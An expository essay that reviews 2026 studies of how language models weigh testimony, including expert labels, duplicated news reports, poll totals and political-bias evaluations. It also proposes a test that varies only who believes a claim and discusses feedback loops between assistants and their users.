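Claimed expertise sways models more than the number of sources that agree. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions and told them that 1, 3, 5 or 9 friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. A random draw decided whether that answer was right, so the group's agreement carried no information. When nine experts were wrong, the models agreed with them on about 37 percent of reading-comprehension questions and 64 percent of moral ones. The figures were 16 and 39 percent for nine other language models, and friends had about as little influence.

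The moral figures partly reflect the models' own opinions, because even without any group the models disagreed with the test's answers on 13 to 38 percent of the moral questions. The gap between experts and everyone else is more informative. The models sensibly give more weight to people who are supposed to be competent, but they don't check whether the label is accurate, so anyone can sway them by calling nine people experts.

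### Spiritual and scientific testimony

A model may also treat witnesses to a religious claim differently from witnesses to a scientific one. Guan (2026) tested this in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, using single sources rather than crowds. The six models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

Guan first reused an experiment in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of grand but meaningless New Age statements on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.34 when the statements were attributed to a scientist and 3.69 when they were attributed to a spiritual guru. Each model answered both as itself and in the role of 301 of the original participants, which made twelve combinations. The model found the guru more credible in ten of them and rated both sources about equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote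 the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the guru's rating fell by 0.4 to 4.6 points, and the model found the scientist more credible in ten of the twelve combinations. The new statements were equally meaningless, so the models were matching speakers to vocabulary.

Guan then used data from 1,004 people who had imagined a trusted expert calling the mechanism behind one of their beliefs "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale for religious beliefs and by 1.13 for scientific ones. When models played the same people, confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but barely changed for religious ones.

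Guan's last experiment, a new one, was set in a fictional village where two men forecast the river's level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Each man then endorsed explanations of village events, some natural (a fever came from conditions in the goat pens) and some spiritual (it came from spirits of the burial ground). The table shows how many points higher, out of 100, each model rated a claim's probability when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

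| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The models rated the spiritual claims at 7 points or less before anyone endorsed them, so a bad endorsement could hardly lower them. Guan therefore repeated the test with the models answering as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. The spiritual claims were now rated between 26 and 63 points before any endorsement. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained for the two Claude models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but closed for Qwen.

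Every model trusted the better forecaster less about natural causes, by about 5 to 18 points, when he said a river spirit told him the levels than when he said he read them off a marked post, even though his record was the same. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the village of spirits, crediting the river spirit raised the advantage his record gave him on spiritual claims from 2 points to 21.

Much of this is good reasoning, since success with river levels is weak evidence of reliability about ghosts. The tolerance for mystery in religion is harder to justify, at least as a response to evidence. The experiments used only four statements and eight pairs of causes, so the exact figures may not apply to other claims. Still, a drafter can't assume that a model which handles testimony about human evolution well will also handle testimony about God well.

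### Copies counted as witnesses

A model needs to account for where believers got their belief, as well as who they are. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that at least 19 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, which no model could check against what it knew. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model accepted.

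| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | The same copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

It can be reasonable to believe a report about a stranger, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The two small models' mistake was to treat three reprints as three independent sources. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. It accepted claims backed by one unverified report 64 percent of the time, so it should have accepted claims backed by three copies of one report about as often,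 but it rejected or declined to judge all of them.

Newer models can do much better if the prompt says exactly how reports depend on each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) invented yes-or-no questions on which two sources each gave three reports. Every report had a 65 percent chance of being right, and the prompt gave enough information to calculate the correct probability. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, about 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

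When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability without help. Telling them to count each source once made their answers less accurate, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The same instruction hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when errors were unrelated but helped it when the reports were copies. A drafter should therefore tell an assistant to discount reports by how much they share, rather than to count each source once.

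A model may identify the more reliable source but not use that information when choosing between reports. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources with different records of accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the two records had no effect on which report it favoured. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. Whether reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. To learn whether a model allows for copying between sources, a tester has to vary the copying and check whether the answers change, because a model that describes the problem correctly may still not account for it in its answers.

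### Totals and written-out evidence

A poll gives a model a total, and models don't always weigh a total as they would weigh the individual cases it counts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. An ideal observer who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50 percent. One more head raises the first estimate to 60 percent but the second only to 51, because the second is based on more tosses.

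Li and colleagues call the amount of evidence behind an estimate its *weight*. To measure it, they added 16 new tosses and compared how strongly the old and new tosses affected the model's answer:

weight = 16 × (effect of the old proportion of heads) / (effect of the new proportion).

If the old tosses matter four times as much as the new ones, they have a weight of 64.

Nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, received either 64 coin tosses in order or only the total numbers of heads and tails. Either form should have had a weight of 64. The tosses in order had weights from 20 to 53, and the totals had weights from 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Qwen3.8-27B gave the totals about four times as much weight as the tosses in order. Qwen3.5-397B gave the totals a weight of 9 when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses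 and 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, although the two questions have the same answer.

Written reasoning largely fixed this. Three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, and then gave both forms weights from 58 to 67. However, a model that miscounted then used the wrong total. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave the tosses.

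People's beliefs usually aren't independent the way coin tosses are, so a poll should normally count for far less than the same number of independent observations. But a model that can't weigh 64 coin tosses consistently may not weigh "64 percent of Americans" consistently either. The same survey might sway it by different amounts depending on whether the results are given as a percentage, a total or a list of individual answers.

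### What developers measure

Developers have published tests of how their models handle political disagreement. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly in American politics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, deep and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66.

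Anthropic also measured how often an answer acknowledged the other side, which Claude Opus 4.1 did most often, at 46 percent. When GPT-5 graded the answers for even-handedness, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments 92 percent of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that it sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

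OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when several deserve coverage, and refusing without good reason. Two versions of GPT-5 had bias scores about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias.

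Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report how often models complied with the Model Spec on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of it. GPT-4o complied with 72 percent, o3 with 80, GPT-5 Instant with 82, GPT-5 Thinking with 89, GPT-5.3 Instant with 84 and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87. Each part had fewer than three prompts on average, so a good overall score is weak evidence of compliance with any one rule. An outside audit by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *SpecEval*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's published rules 84 percent of the time, averaged across three AI graders. Newer models weren't always more compliant, and GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o on OpenAI's rules.

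None of these tests varies how many people hold a view. Suppose Americans split 52 to 48 on a tax. In a 300-word answer, a model that always gives both sides equal room would write 150 words on each, and a model that divides space by popularity would write 156 and 144. Both would look even-handed. The difference would show only on questions where one side is small, and a test built around the two main American parties has few of those.

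Another method is to ask users how slanted an answer seems. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. That finding is useful, but the method measures bias by how many people perceive it, even on questions of fact.

### A test that varies only the believers

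Anyone with access to a model can test for weighting by numbers directly. Start with about 25 claims of different kinds: established facts such as human evolution, claims about an invented town for which there is little evidence, and moral and religious claims. Write a short summary of the evidence for each one and keep it identical in every prompt. Then add a sentence about who believes the claim, and vary three things in it:

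- the share who believe it (1, 50 or 90 percent);
- whether the people surveyed are members of the public or specialists with a good record;
- whether they judged the claim separately or repeated whichever of two disagreeing teachers they happened to have.

These make twelve versions. A thirteenth leaves the sentence out. A fourteenth replaces it with an irrelevant figure, such as the percentage of residents who own a bicycle, because any number near a question might shift the model's estimate. The people surveyed should be a small or fictional group, because if the prompt says that 1 percent of Americans accept evolution, the model may detect that the figure is false and discount the rest of the prompt.

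A test should separately measure how confident the model is in the claim, how much space it gives each view, and what stance it takes. To measure confidence, the tester should ask for a probability from 0 to 100. To measure space and stance, the tester should ask the question in a new conversation, as an ordinary user would. Graders who can't see the sentence about how many people believe the claim should then count the words spent explaining each view, note which view comes first, and record whether the answer endorses the claim, rejects it or declines to say. They should also rate how sure the answer sounds, since a model can give a claim a 95 percent probability and still write as if it were equally likely to be true or false.

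If a model's probabilities vary by about 20 points from one answer to the next, a tester needs roughly 250 answers per version to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point change. Ten answers on each of 25 claims would be enough if all the answers were independent. But answers about the same claim tend to err in the same direction, so adding claims is better than adding repeats.

Some of the prompts should have an answer the tester can calculate. Suppose a claim about the invented town starts at 50 percent, and ten residents who are each right 60 percent of the time split nine to one in its favour. If they judged separately, their lead of eight multiplies the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26, and the model should be about 96 percent confident. If the nine were all repeating one neighbour, there is only one independent opinion on each side, and the model should stay at 50 percent.

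The next table shows what a sound policy predicts as the stated share of believers rises from 1 to 90 percent.

| Claim and believers | Confidence | Space | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established fact, members of the public | No change | At most a sentence about the disagreement | No change |
| Little evidence, specialists who judged separately | Rises a lot | More on the specialists' reasons | May go from rejecting or declining to endorsing |
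| Little evidence, specialists who repeated their teachers | No change | Little change | No change |
| Moral or religious claim, members of the public | Little or no change | Room for the best arguments at every share | No change |

If a model becomes less confident in human evolution when fewer members of a club accept it, it is treating popularity as evidence on a question that far better evidence has settled. If it gives specialists who repeated their teachers as much weight as specialists who judged separately, it is treating repeated opinions as independent evidence. A model can also make the opposite mistake by ignoring the good evidence that independent specialists provide when it has little else to go on.

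If the stance changes but the confidence doesn't, the model is going along with people without treating them as better informed, which psychologists call *normative* conformity. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) isolated this by having models vote on choices with no correct answer, such as apple or banana, after being told what others preferred. If only the space changes, the model may be following a rule like the one in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, so the tester should check what the developer intended before calling it a fault. If the bicycle figure has the same effect as the share of believers, the model is reacting to the number itself.

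A tester should run every test both with and without written reasoning, and present some survey results as totals instead of percentages, since Li and colleagues found that both choices can change how much weight a model gives the same evidence.

### When the crowd has asked an assistant

Even a model that passes this test will get less information from polls as more people consult assistants. Suppose each person adopts an assistant's answer with probability *s*, otherwise judges the question alone, and is equally likely to be right either way. Two people's errors match perfectly if both adopted the answer and are unrelated otherwise, so their correlation is *s*². By the formula for the effective number of voices, a crowd of any size then gives no more information than 1/*s*² independent people. That limit is 100 people if a tenth of the crowd adopts the assistant's answer, and four if half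 does.

People who didn't ask the assistant still provide separate evidence, but only if someone can tell who they are. Pollsters could therefore ask respondents whether they had consulted an AI system about the question.

Consulting several assistants helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. Yet at least two advisers will be on each side about 61 percent of the time. Independent advisers should therefore often disagree, and if 20 assistants nearly always agree on hard questions, shared training data may be the reason.

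A feedback loop can form if assistants also learn from their users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each make their own observations and also listen to one assistant, which pools everyone's beliefs. The users don't allow for the fact that the assistant's answer already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions again in every round. Let *U* be the number of users, λ₁ the trust the assistant places in each user, and λ₂ the trust each user places in the assistant, where 1 means as much as in themselves. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

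*U* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough. Even with a billion users, the outcome depends on how the assistant pools their beliefs. If it takes an average, each user's weight is 1/*U* and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. Many might do that on a question like the age of the Earth, though few would on one about their own street.

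Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In one run, opinions that started in two camps bunched tightly together after 200 rounds of consulting a shared authority. Real people may converge less, since small models are especially prone to follow a majority. In real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower after some new GPT releases, although in some cases variety grew over time. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also change who uses ChatGPT and what they use it for.

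Training might weaken the feedback loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that models trained to respond to new evidence, but not to relayed copies of old evidence, produced less amplification in a simulation where a model's predictions shaped its later inputs.

An assistant that endorsed the majority view would make the loop worse. Suppose 55 percent of people hold a view, and each year a random fifth of the population asks the assistant and adopts its answer. The majority grows to 64 percent after one year, 71 percent after two and 77 percent after three, although nobody has learned anything new about the question. A poll taken before people began asking assistants may therefore be better evidence than a later poll that shows a much larger majority.
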